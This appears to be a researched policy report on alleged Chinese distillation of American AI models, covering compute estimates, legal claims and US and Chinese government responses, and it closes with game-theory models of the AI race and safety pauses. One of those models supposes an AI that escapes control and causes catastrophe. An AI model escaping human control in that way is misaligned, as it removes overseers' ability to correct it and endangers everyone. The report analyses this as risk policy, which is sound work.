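| Alleged campaign | Exchanges | Tokens | Compared with V3's pre-training data | Compared with 4 billion fine-tuning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot, disclosed in February | 3.4 million | 34–85 billion | 0.2–0.6% | 9–21 times |
| DeepSeek, July | 12.1 million | 121–303 billion | 0.8–2% | 30–76 times |
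| MiniMax, disclosed in February | 13 million | 130–325 billion | 0.9–2.2% | 33–81 times |
| Moonshot, May to July | 23 million | 230–575 billion | 1.6–3.9% | 58–144 times |
| Alibaba, May to July | 151 million | 1.5–3.8 trillion | 10–26% | 378–944 times |

These figures only illustrate scale, because outsiders don't know which exchanges a developer kept or which model it trained on them. A coding agent also resends much of the earlier conversation with each request, so the same text may count many times. If Alibaba's exchanges averaged 1,000 tokens of new text, they would total 151 billion tokens, or about 1 per cent of V3's pre-training data.

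Lambert thought that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect, but that the Moonshot and MiniMax campaigns disclosed in February could meaningfully improve a model's post-training (the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow pre-training). Olmo 3's fine-tuning set had 20 billion tokens, and he thought ten times as many would be reasonable. He wrote before Anthropic attributed 12.1 million exchanges to DeepSeek over two weeks in July, so his view of DeepSeek's campaign may no longer hold.

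Small datasets can still matter. *Why Can Distillation Work with Limited Resources?* (2026) found that a distilled model reasoned more flexibly than either its base model or models trained only by reinforcement learning. The distilled model tried several approaches and monitored its own reasoning more often.

### What copied answers contribute

Lambert later argued in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that copied answers mainly give a model its first examples of a skill. They help most when a company enters a new field, such as research-level physics, where American models are far ahead. The company then has to generate and filter more data and run extensive reinforcement learning.

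That last stage is hard to outsource, because generating the student's own attempts uses most of the compute in reinforcement learning. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, agrees that the major gains come from reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Zyphra also distils other models, because it is much cheaper than hiring experts to write examples. Both writers know the technique well but have an interest in defending it.

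Lambert thinks distillation is becoming less important as reinforcement learning grows. He also says Claude Fable 5 came out too late to have affected Kimi K3 much, which contradicts the three agencies. Developers of open models have often got better results from a smaller teacher than from the strongest one, so access to the newest Claude may help less than the accusations imply.

### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

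DeepSeek's famous cost figure is for V3, although Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* attaches a similar one to R1. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) calculates it by multiplying 2.788 million hours of H800 use by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour:

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
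| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.01 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The chip-hours are plausible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) predicted about 2.5 million from general formulas, using the model's size and slightly less data than the model was trained on. But the chip-hours leave out earlier research and experiments, which can cost more than the final run, as Epoch AI found at MiniMax and Z.AI.

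The agencies object that the figure also omits the "true cost" of distilled data. If they mean what DeepSeek paid for access, the omission is probably small. OpenAI charged $10 per million tokens of GPT-4o output in late 2024, so even 4 billion tokens would have cost about $40,000. The objection is much stronger if they mean the cost of developing the teacher model, which DeepSeek would not have had to pay. The $5.6 million also excludes the cost of developing DeepSeek's own early R1-series model, from which V3 learned some of its reasoning.

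### What DeepSeek did without a teacher

In the peer-reviewed version of *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek said it had pre-trained V3 on ordinary web pages and e-books, with no deliberately added synthetic data. R1's first reasoning examples came from its forerunner, R1-Zero. Human annotators and V3 then rewrote them to make them more readable. DeepSeek's researchers also told the journal's reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. These statements cover R1 and the original V3, not DeepSeek's later models.

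R1-Zero is the best evidence for DeepSeek's account. Reinforcement learning with fixed scoring rules raised its score on the AIME mathematics competition from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, without any worked examples at that stage. However, its base model had already been trained on many web pages that contained reasoning, including answers by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek says this exposure helped the model produce plausible solutions that reinforcement learning could then improve.

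DeepSeek also published methods that other developers could test and use:

- **Multi-head latent attention** compresses the model's stored record of earlier text, so it needs less memory to write an answer.
- **8-bit training** uses shorter numbers for many calculations, which saves time and memory. DeepSeek said it was the first to prove this method on an extremely large model.
- **Group Relative Policy Optimization**, the group-average scoring behind R1, removes the need for a second large model to estimate how good each answer is.

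The French developer Mistral used the third method in 2025 to train a reasoning model without copying another model's reasoning. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* also cites innovations that American researchers recognise and argues that distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent.

Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open source AI* argues that Kimi K3 came too close to the best American models for distillation alone to explain it. But a company that copied very well would also come close. Pre-training a model of K3's size is better evidence of independent skill.

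### Can a model's writing reveal its teacher?

A method nicknamed "slop forensics" finds the words and phrases that each model uses unusually often, then groups models that overuse similar ones into a family tree. Epoch AI says the results could suggest that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to Gemini's. But Epoch AI is unsure how much weight to give the results, and has also heard suggestions that Anthropic trained on data from DeepSeek's models.

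Two models can share habits because their developers used the same public dataset or web pages full of ChatGPT's answers. Developers who distill a model can remove telltale phrases, and a teacher model used only to grade answers may leave no trace of its style. Some Chinese models identify themselves as Claude, which Lambert attributes to fine-tuning on Claude's reasoning. This suggests that their training data included text from Claude, but it doesn't show how much or whether that text made the models more capable.

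A better test would be to train the same model twice, once with American models' outputs and once without. Only the developer has the data to do that.

### How much compute can distillation replace?

Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation lets a company reach broadly similar capabilities with several times less compute, though probably not ten times less. One of its examples is Olmo 3, which beat the best open models of its size with a sixth as many training tokens. Distillation was only part of Olmo 3's method, so it does not explain the whole reduction.

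Suppose distillation cuts the compute a developer needs by two-thirds. A company with a tenth of its rival's compute would still need other methods about 3.3 times as efficient as its rival's, or have to accept a weaker model. With the 36-fold gap estimated for DeepSeek, those methods would need to be 12 times as efficient.

*Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that analysts also credit Chinese developers' efficiency. Lambert thinks Chinese developers are only slightly more efficient than American ones. Chinese developers can also copy ideas without copying outputs. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, helped by knowing that such a model was possible.

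Even if distillation explains little of China's progress, the rest may not be homegrown. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) also count smuggled chips, purchased training tasks, espionage, returning researchers and the use of American models in research as outside contributions.

These estimates matter for chip controls. Just Security argues that distillation undermines the controls because it lets Chinese companies obtain capabilities that American companies spent billions developing. Lambert similarly argues that using an American model to produce data is a way of renting its owner's chips, and is much easier than smuggling tens of thousands of them.

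Distillation therefore weakens chip controls, but Chinese developers still need chips for pre-training, reinforcement learning and serving customers. Lambert concludes that limiting chip sales would have far more effect than trying to block distillation.

### A partial test in late 2026

If distillation matters, better defences should slow Chinese developers. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.AI missed its November target for GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters. One person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on more effective safeguards against distillation. The new limits on overseas compute could push the release into 2027.

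Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. That would be a larger setback than Z.AI's delay so far, but the comparison involves different companies and relies on anonymous sources. The American lead has also grown since the autumn. Better defences against distillation could have contributed, but so could faster American progress and shortages of compute.

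Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that cutting off distillation completely would be a temporary setback. Independent start-ups would suffer most, because companies such as Xiaomi and ByteDance have large supplies of their own data.

### Can a follower that copies overtake?

If the agencies are right, American releases largely determine how fast Chinese models improve. A distiller needs access to a model before it can collect answers, and then needs time to train on them. Even if it copied perfectly, a distiller that trained for three months would fall about 3.5 points behind on Epoch AI's index at the usual rate of American progress. Kimi K3 was about 5 points behind. American companies could widen the gap by keeping their strongest models private.

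If distillation is only one factor in China's progress, withholding American models would slow Chinese developers less, because they could continue to improve through their own research. Their access to compute would matter more.

The White House wrote in an April 2026 memo that distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original". In *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, Lebovic (2026) quotes the memo and replies that this is no longer always true, citing the cybersecurity skills of Z.AI's GLM 5.1. A distilled model can surpass a teacher by combining the strengths of several teachers, or by improving further through reinforcement learning. Lambert points out that Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet once outperformed the larger Opus, partly because Anthropic had distilled Opus into it so well.

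It is easier for a distilled model to beat one teacher model at some tasks than to take the overall lead. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier of its index since 2023 had been American. Distillation could help a Chinese company get close enough that a breakthrough would put it ahead, but that breakthrough could not come from the teacher model's answers.

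## Is unauthorised distillation illegal, and how have the two governments responded?

No American law bans distillation as such, and Reuters says it is not illegal. A company can still break the law in how it obtains a model's answers, especially if it returns under false names after a ban. American officials call this theft and have threatened sanctions, but by mid-October 2026 they had not blacklisted any company for it. China's government defends distillation as normal practice and has promised countermeasures if the United States punishes Chinese developers.

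"Theft" is a loose description of distillation because, as Sokhansanj (2026) points out in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, distillers do not break into a developer's systems or copy its weights or source code. The fullest legal analysis, Variant's *License to Distill*, separates how a distiller gets a model's answers from what it does with them. Variant is an investment firm that sees distillation as a check on the biggest developers, so it has an interest in the legal outcome, but it relies on published court decisions that readers can check. None of the decisions discussed below concerned the distillation of a commercial language model.

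### Breach of contract

An American company would have to prove that the distiller agreed to its terms, broke them and caused it a loss. Courts routinely enforce terms that customers accept by clicking a button. Anthropic's terms forbid customers to train competing models on Claude, give false account details, share logins or try to get around its protective measures.

The ban on training could be unenforceable because federal copyright law overrides some contract claims that are really about copying. In 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed a suit by X, Musk's social network, against Bright Data, a company that collected posts from the site. The judge objected that X was using its standard terms to control content as if it owned it. Anthropic has a similar problem, since it assigns any rights in Claude's answers to the customer. But most courts have let such contract claims go ahead,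 and Anthropic has a clearer agreement with its paying customers than a free website has with its visitors.

The rules on accounts are easier to enforce because they govern conduct rather than copying. But the company would still have to show that the false accounts themselves did damage, which X failed to do.

A contract also binds only the people who made it. A developer that buys transcripts from a transfer station has no contract with Anthropic, so Anthropic would have to prove that the developer and the station worked together. Monash Lens' *AI distillation and the law* notes that when traffic runs through many accounts and intermediaries, it is hard even to prove who acted and what harm they caused.

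### Copyright

To claim copyright infringement, the company must own a protected work that the distiller copied. Distillers copy only the model's answers, and the US Copyright Office holds that material generated by AI alone has no copyright. A company could argue that the answers are adaptations of its weights, but a training process sets the weights, rather than a human author. The federal law against breaking digital locks applies only if the lock protects a copyrighted work.

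### Trade secrets

For a trade-secret claim, a company must show that it took reasonable steps to keep the information secret and that the defendant got it by "improper means". The statute's definition of improper means includes misrepresentation, so using thousands of fake accounts might qualify, but buying a product and studying how it works is lawful.

Identifying the secret is harder, because any customer can see the model's answers. Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* describes a theory in which the secret is everything the model has learned. According to Variant, no court has held that answers collected in bulk can be treated as equivalent to the secrets used to produce them.

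In the closest precedent, *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), a federal appeals court held that using a bot to collect millions of insurance quotes could be improper, even though anyone could look up each quote. But those quotes came from a private database, and the case also involved copied software code.

Sokhansanj wrote in July that a trade-secret claim would be stronger if distillers had obtained a model's full hidden reasoning, but saw no evidence that they had. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic alleged in October that distillers were extracting Claude's reasoning. If Anthropic can prove this, its trade-secret case is stronger than it was in the summer.

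### Fraud and unauthorised access

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law, offers the most promising claim. The company would need to show that it had blocked the distiller's access and that the distiller regained it by deception. Breaking the terms of use is generally not enough, because the Supreme Court held in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that people do not violate the act merely by using access they already have for an improper purpose.

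Courts have accepted that theory in cases about automated data collection, so each ban helps a developer's legal case as well as interrupting the traffic. In *United States v. Cuomo*, an appeals court also upheld the convictions of people who entered other people's details on a public state website to extract protected records. A company that sues must prove at least $5,000 in losses, and courts disagree about whether the cost of investigating an intrusion counts.

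Even a successful lawsuit might achieve little, because American judgments are hard to enforce against companies in China. Just Security notes that criminal charges would face the same problem.

### Washington's response

In a memo of 23 April 2026, the White House promised to share information with American developers, help them coordinate, develop best practices and "explore a range of measures" against the foreign companies responsible for unauthorised distillation. The next day the State Department told its diplomats to warn other governments and sent Beijing a formal message, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that the plan would frighten Chinese developers.

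The US government's language grew stronger after the release of Kimi K3 in July. On 21 July the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, threatened sanctions against Chinese developers that had built their models on "theft". According to Fedasiuk, he said the government was "finding watermarks" of American models in many Chinese ones. If he meant marks that American developers had deliberately hidden in their models' outputs, these would be much better evidence of distillation than similar phrasing.

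The next day Michael Kratsios said that Moonshot had built an internal platform that switched between ways of reaching American models to avoid detection. He called legitimate distillation vital to open AI development and objected only to the "large-scale, covert" kind. Kratsios did not explain how the government knew about the platform, according to *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* (Johnson, 2026). Moonshot disputed the charge and published K3's weights on 27 July.

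US Commerce Department officials also raised the matter privately that month, telling Chinese regulators at meetings in Chengdu that collecting American models' outputs could in some cases amount to intellectual-property theft. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against actual theft, but made no concrete commitments. Reuters' account of the Chinese reply comes from an American official, and neither government agency commented.

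The September advisory imposed no penalties. It recommended the account monitoring and altered answers described earlier, and urged American developers to treat their models' answers as a way valuable information can leak, according to Hsiao (2026), in *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers*.

Congress has considered tougher measures. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* reports the committee vote on the main House bill, Nextgov's *Tech Bills of the Week* (2026) describes its Senate counterpart, and Johnson's *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (2026) covers a milder proposal. By mid-October, the full House and a Senate committee had passed different versions of the defence bill, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026).

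| Proposal | What it would do | Last reported stage (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act | Create a public list of "attackers", consider them for the trade blacklist and let the president sanction them | House committee approved it 43–0 in April |
| BLADE Act | Publish a list of distillers and direct agencies to impose export controls and financial sanctions on them | Introduced in the Senate in August |
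| China FIREWALL Act | Ban federal agencies from using Chinese models or software built on them | Introduced in the House on 1 October |
| Section 1651 of the Senate defence bill | Bar the Pentagon from using models by ten Chinese developers, or models derived from them | Not law in mid-October |
| Bill on federal guidance | Have the government's standards institute advise companies on countering distillation | Announced on 22 October |

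Zhou reports that as of October the US government had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on its trade blacklist, the Entity List, for distillation. Z.AI was already on the list, but for allegedly helping to modernise China's military. The November rule on rented chips hurt Chinese developers more than anything the US government had done about distillation.

### Beijing's reply

China's embassy in Washington called the April accusations "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. On 9 September, the day after the advisory, China's Commerce Ministry said the allegations were groundless and had no legal basis. It described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and accused the United States of a double standard. The ministry also said China would take "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress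 Chinese AI companies, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state-run Global Times.

The Chinese Foreign Ministry responded more mildly. Its spokeswoman, Mao Ning, rejected "unfounded accusations or smears" but called for more cooperation, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). Trump and Xi were due to hold talks later that month.

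The Commerce Ministry's reported reply defends distillation, which the American agencies also accept as a legitimate technique. It doesn't address the alleged fake accounts, and the ministry didn't say what its countermeasures would be. Just Security argues that limits on critical minerals would be the most damaging, since American AI developers have little business in China to lose.

### Is there a double standard?

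American developers trained their models on other people's books, songs and websites, often without permission. They also distil each other's models. According to Sokhansanj, Musk acknowledged under oath in his court case against Sam Altman that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models at least to some extent. Musk said that AI companies generally do this.

American courts have not given developers blanket permission to train on other people's work. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a judge accepted that training on books was fair use, an exception to copyright, but Anthropic still faced claims that it had downloaded pirated copies. It settled those claims for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book (Fortune, 2026). Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell have since sued Anthropic for allegedly taking song lyrics and sheet music from pirate collections (Fortune, 2026).

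The case of ROSS Intelligence is closer to distillation. ROSS trained a legal search tool on case summaries from Westlaw, a competitor. In February 2025 a federal court in Delaware ruled that this was not fair use, but limited the ruling to non-generative AI, according to Variant. A federal appeals court also ruled against ROSS in September 2026, according to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026). These rulings would help Anthropic against a distiller only if Claude's answers were protected by copyright, as Westlaw's human-written summaries are. Music publishers and authors could also cite the rulings against Anthropic.

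Reddit has sued Anthropic, accusing it of collecting posts in breach of the site's terms. Anthropic argued that copyright law overrides Reddit's claims. A federal judge rejected that argument in March 2026 and sent the case back to a state court, where Anthropic has made the argument again. If it succeeds, distillers could use the same argument against Anthropic's own ban on training competing models.

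The double-standard charge is therefore fair when American developers object to others learning from their models' outputs, but it is weaker as a defence of using fake accounts. *Bartz* also distinguished between training on a work and obtaining it illegally, and Anthropic paid to settle the allegation that it had obtained works illegally. Just Security argues that American developers can be sued in American courts, while Chinese developers are mostly beyond those courts' reach, and that the government's security concerns don't depend on American companies being blameless.

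The main House bill contains a double standard. As introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) covers only foreign distillers, so it would not apply if xAI broke OpenAI's terms to train Grok.

### Which measures would work, and who would bear the cost?

**Identity checks** make fake accounts more expensive and help a company prove that a banned customer has returned. Transfer stations can respond by using stolen identities. The checks also burden people who lack the right documents or need anonymity, and small research groups that want to start work quickly.

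**Detection by individual companies** has the best evidence behind it so far. In October, Anthropic said new safeguards had cut by 90 to 99 per cent the amount of reasoning that distillers could extract, and that it had banned tens of thousands of accounts. A source quoted by The Business Times partly blamed such safeguards for the delay to Z.AI's GLM-5.5, although Z.AI still released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, in November.

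Anthropic puts its detector's false-positive rate below 0.1 per cent. If that rate applied to accounts, the detector could still wrongly flag up to 100 of every 100,000 honest customers. Anthropic also charges for some requests it considers malicious even when it returns no usable answer, so a mistake could cost a customer money.

**Shared detection** would make it harder for distillers to move from one provider to another after a ban. American companies already exchange some information through the Frontier Model Forum, but uncertainty about antitrust law limits what they share. Just Security calls on regulators to confirm that narrow exchanges of security information are legal, as they did for cybersecurity in 2014. This looks like the easiest improvement available, provided companies share technical signs of fraud and not customers' conversations. They would also need a way to correct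 errors, because a shared blacklist could shut an innocent researcher out of every major model.

**Secretly altered answers** could spoil a distiller's training data, but they are the worst option for honest users, who can't complain about mistakes they don't know about. Altering answers only when the company is nearly certain that a user is distilling its model reduces this risk, but nobody outside the company can check how well this works.

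**Sanctions** could do more damage to Chinese developers, but it is less clear that they would stop distillation. The United States added Z.AI to the Entity List in January 2025, and Anthropic accused it of distilling Claude in the summer of 2026. This is only a partial test of deterrence, because Z.AI was not listed for distillation and could not have got off the list by stopping. Just Security favours gradual penalties with clear conditions for lifting them. Full financial sanctions could also disrupt American companies that have built products on Chinese open-weight models, and could provoke new mineral controls.

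Broad definitions are the greatest threat to open research. Section 1651 would cover models substantially derived from restricted Chinese ones, including through distillation, so an American developer that derived its model from Kimi might lose Pentagon customers. Under the House bill, an attack includes violating terms that forbid training on a model's outputs, even without a fake account. As introduced, the bill could apply to a Canadian university as well as a Chinese company. The Center for Data Innovation (2026) criticises it for relying heavily on terms of service, which would let American companies help decide whom their government can sanction.

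Fedasiuk would instead sanction large-scale fraud but not distillation itself. The House bill already covers false credentials and evasion of access controls, so Congress could come close to that approach by removing the clauses that rely only on contract terms.

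## What do formal models say about racing and safety?

In most formal models of the AI race, competition can push developers into risks that all of them would rather avoid. In some models, each side slows down out of self-interest once the danger is great enough, while in others greater danger has no effect or even speeds up the race. The difference comes from a few assumptions, and nobody has measured most of them for the United States and China.

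These models reduce a contest to a few players, the choices open to each, and a number for how much each player values each outcome. The modeller then looks for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can do better by changing only their own choice.

### Cutting safety to stay ahead

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

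A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity, or how much it minds losing. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that two teams know each other's capabilities and that the leader is ahead by Δ:

1. The leader chooses safety s. To overtake it, the follower must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ.
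2. If the follower does this, it wins, and its AI works with a probability of about s − Δ. Overtaking is therefore worth s − Δ to the follower.
3. If the follower lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e).
4. The follower holds back as long as s(1 − e) is at least s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader wants as much safety as it can afford without losing, so it chooses Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ/e is more than 1. With a lead of 0.2, the results are:

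| Enmity | Leader's safety | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.0 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 1.0 | 0.2 | 80% |

A larger lead makes the race safer and greater enmity makes it more dangerous, but one policy can increase both. If chip controls increased the American lead from 0.2 to 0.3 but also raised enmity from 0.5 to 1, the risk would rise from 60 to 70 per cent.

### Why knowing more can raise the risk

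Armstrong and colleagues also compare races that differ in how much the teams know about capabilities. They draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a maximum of 2, their formulas give a risk of zero if neither team knows either team's capability, 33 per cent if each knows only its own, and 42 per cent if each knows both.

A team that doesn't know where it stands relative to its rival has little reason to cut safety. Its rival could be far ahead or far behind, so a small cut would rarely change who wins, but it would make the team's AI more dangerous if it won. The team has more reason to cut safety if it knows its rival is close behind, because a small cut might then decide the race.

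More information can sometimes reduce the risk. With an enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability of 1, the risk is 56 per cent if each team knows only its own capability and 42 per cent if both know everything. A weak team that can't see its rival's capability cuts safety in case the rival is ahead, but it has no need to if it can see that it has a comfortable lead.

### Three companies and a common rule

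*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race between three companies rather than between states. They compete through a critical period that starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company decides how much of its compute to use to make its models more capable. Arriving early improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any one company ruins all three.

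Slower development gives safety research more time. In Gan's model, a year of ordinary safety research cuts the danger at every later stage by 64 per cent. Delay also means spending longer at each dangerous stage, but with these inputs the research more than offsets the added risk.

| Case | Compute spent on capability research | Length of critical period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
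| All three race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One holds back alone | 0.06% for one, 35% for the others | about 20 months for the others | 57% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

A company that speeds up endangers all three but counts only a third of the danger it adds. It also keeps the whole benefit of its head start. It will therefore accept another month of delay only if that month reduces the cumulative hazard (the sum of the monthly risks) by at least:

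N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

Here N is the number of companies (3), r is the monthly discount rate (0.25 per cent), κ measures how much a head start improves the odds of winning (0.075), and π is the prize's share of the industry's value (0.5). The result is about 8.3 per cent a month. Under a common rule, no company gains a head start and the companies together take all of the danger into account, so a reduction of 0.25 per cent is enough.

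One company's restraint achieves only 27 per cent of what the common rule would, because the other two still compete for the prize and either can still cause the catastrophe. By the same logic, the White House Accord of September 2026 would not slow the race, because it sets no limit on speed. If every company raised its safety research from 5 to 25 per cent of its compute, all three would also race faster, and the risk of catastrophe would fall only from 75 to 54 per cent.

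These inputs are illustrative. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing companies spend half their compute on capability research, and sets κ to a value that makes them choose to. The model therefore shows how strong the competitive motive would have to be to produce such a race, not that companies behave this way. If the risk at full speed is 25 per cent, the common rule lowers it to about 4 per cent. If that full-speed risk is below about 12 per cent, no value of κ produces the assumed race.

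The figures also can't be applied directly to governments. A state can order its companies to stop, and it values security as well as sales.

### When a leader pauses

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time and respond to each other. The two economists think their results might also apply to the United States and China. Safety advances at a fixed speed, g, slower than the top development speed of 1. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays at or below the level safety has reached. Beyond that level, a disaster could end both firms' profits. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β.

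The simplest version has a constant disaster rate, λ, whenever the leading firm is ahead of safety. If both firms race instead of keeping pace with safety, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β), but they expose themselves to λ. Both are better off pacing if:

λ > (1 − g)(α − β)

A leader whose rival never slows down faces a harder choice. The rival's progress will hurt it either way, so slowing down costs it (1 − g)α in profit growth. It gains from slowing down only if:

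λ > (1 − g)α

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, these limits are 0.5 and 1:

- If the disaster rate is below 0.5, the firms race, and no lasting agreement to keep pace with safety can hold.
- Between 0.5 and 1, both racing and pacing are equilibria. Both firms would prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about alone.
- Above 1, perpetual racing is no longer an equilibrium, because the leader gains by slowing down even if its rival doesn't.

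In the middle range, racing can persist for very little gain. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader facing a rival that always races would earn 0.3448 by racing and 0.3396 by slowing down for a while, so it keeps racing for an advantage of 1.5 per cent.

In the pacing equilibrium, a leader whose AI has advanced beyond what safety allows pauses while its rival catches up, and the two then advance together as safety improves. The leader pauses only if safety is not too far behind. Otherwise it keeps racing, because waiting would give up too much growth and its existing models would remain dangerous in the meantime. If the United States paused in this way, China would draw level with it, which is the opposite of the "unquestioned and unchallenged" dominance that Trump called for in the AI Action Plan.

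Secrecy makes pacing harder. If a firm can hide new models for a time L, it can secretly build a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival responds. With the values above and a discount rate of 3, pacing survives a delay of up to 0.61 units of time at a disaster rate of 0.9, but only 0.09 at a rate of 0.6. (A unit of time is how long a racing firm takes to gain one unit of capability.)

Being able to see cheating makes restraint safer in Fudenberg and Koh's model, because firms can respond to it. Information has a different effect in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where teams choose a safety level once, so learning that a rival is close only tempts them to lower it.

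*Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by the same two economists (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), studies a harsher case, in which stopping is permanent and only further development is dangerous. In one example, two firms that split the market evenly whatever they do stop after 1 unit of time, with a 22 per cent chance of disaster. If the firm with the better technology wins a larger share, they stop after 1.9 to 3.5 units, and the chance of disaster rises to between 44 and 78 per cent.

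Those results assume that each firm sees immediately when the other stops. If firms find out too slowly, racing until disaster also becomes an equilibrium. If each firm also thinks the other would probably keep racing no matter what, racing until disaster is the only equilibrium.

### Could self-interest lead two states to stop?

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) disputes an argument often made by critics of a moratorium on superintelligence, that it would go against each country's interests. The paper models two states that can each race or pause. If a state races and wins, there is a 15 per cent chance that its AI escapes control and causes a catastrophe for both states. A state that pauses and still wins does so safely. The model measures the harm from a catastrophe, C, relative to the benefit of winning safely, which is set at 1.

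Suppose that the states are equally capable, that the loser gets nothing, and that small differences in capability matter a great deal. A state that races while its rival pauses raises its chance of winning from 50 to 82 per cent, a gain of 0.32. But there is now a 12 per cent chance (0.82 × 0.15) that it wins and loses control, which costs it both the prize and C. Racing stops paying when:

0.12 × (1 + C) > 0.32

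Neither state gains by breaking a mutual pause if C, the harm of a catastrophe relative to the benefit of winning, is above about 1.6. But a state that expects its rival to race will still race unless C is above about 8.9. Between those values, the outcome depends on whether each state trusts the other to pause. If the loser keeps 30 per cent of the prize's value, the thresholds fall to 0.8 and 5.9.

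A state with a large lead, 0.3 on the model's scale, does better to pause no matter what its rival does, because it would still have an 82 per cent chance of winning. The weaker state then races unless C is above about 3.9, since cutting safety is its only real chance of winning.

Anyone who takes human extinction seriously would probably put C above all these limits, so the argument depends on how governments see the danger. Roussel and colleagues cite open letters, opinion polls, the first AI safety summit and Biden's 2023 order on AI as signs that concern is growing. Much of that evidence predates the Trump administration's efforts to reduce scrutiny of AI companies, and public concern doesn't show how a government weighs catastrophe against victory. Two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until there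 is broad agreement that developers can build it safely.

### How long a pause could last

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds cheating and the passage of time to a two-country model. The table shows the value of each outcome to the country making the choice.

| | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| **It pauses** | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| **It advances** | 3.2 | 1.0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by advancing, no matter what the other does, so both advance and get 1.0 each instead of the 2.5 they would get if neither did. Monitoring can change that. A country caught cheating in time also gets 1.0, because its rival restarts. If p is the chance of being caught in time, the expected payoff from cheating is 1.0 × p + 3.2 × (1 − p), which is no more than 2.5 once p reaches about 32 per cent.

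The time available for catching a cheat shrinks during the pause, because both countries keep adding compute. In Gan's example, a country that starts six months behind would need 12 months to catch up secretly at the start of the pause, but 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two. Monitoring has to intensify to compensate. After about 19 months, the monitoring needed would cost more than either country gains from cooperating.

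The follower starts with 12 months to make up, not six, because much of its progress comes from learning from the leader. This gets harder as the gap closes and there is less left to learn. In a simplified version of the model:

catch-up time / original lag = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u

The variable u is the ratio of the progress the follower learns from the leader to the progress it makes on its own. If 80 per cent of the follower's progress comes from the leader, it takes about 12 months to close a six-month lag after the leader stops. At 50 per cent it takes about eight months, and at zero it takes six.

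The dispute over distillation therefore affects how risky an American pause would be. If the NSA, CISA and FBI are right that Chinese developers depend heavily on American models, the United States could pause for longer than its lead suggests. However, Gan's ratio covers every way of learning from a leader, including published research.

Gan's estimates of the danger also depend on what happens after one country finishes. With a two-year mutual pause, the estimated chance of catastrophe is 7 per cent if the first country to finish can end the danger for everyone, perhaps by intervening against unsafe projects, and 79 per cent if the other country's project continues.

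### Racing towards a shared disaster

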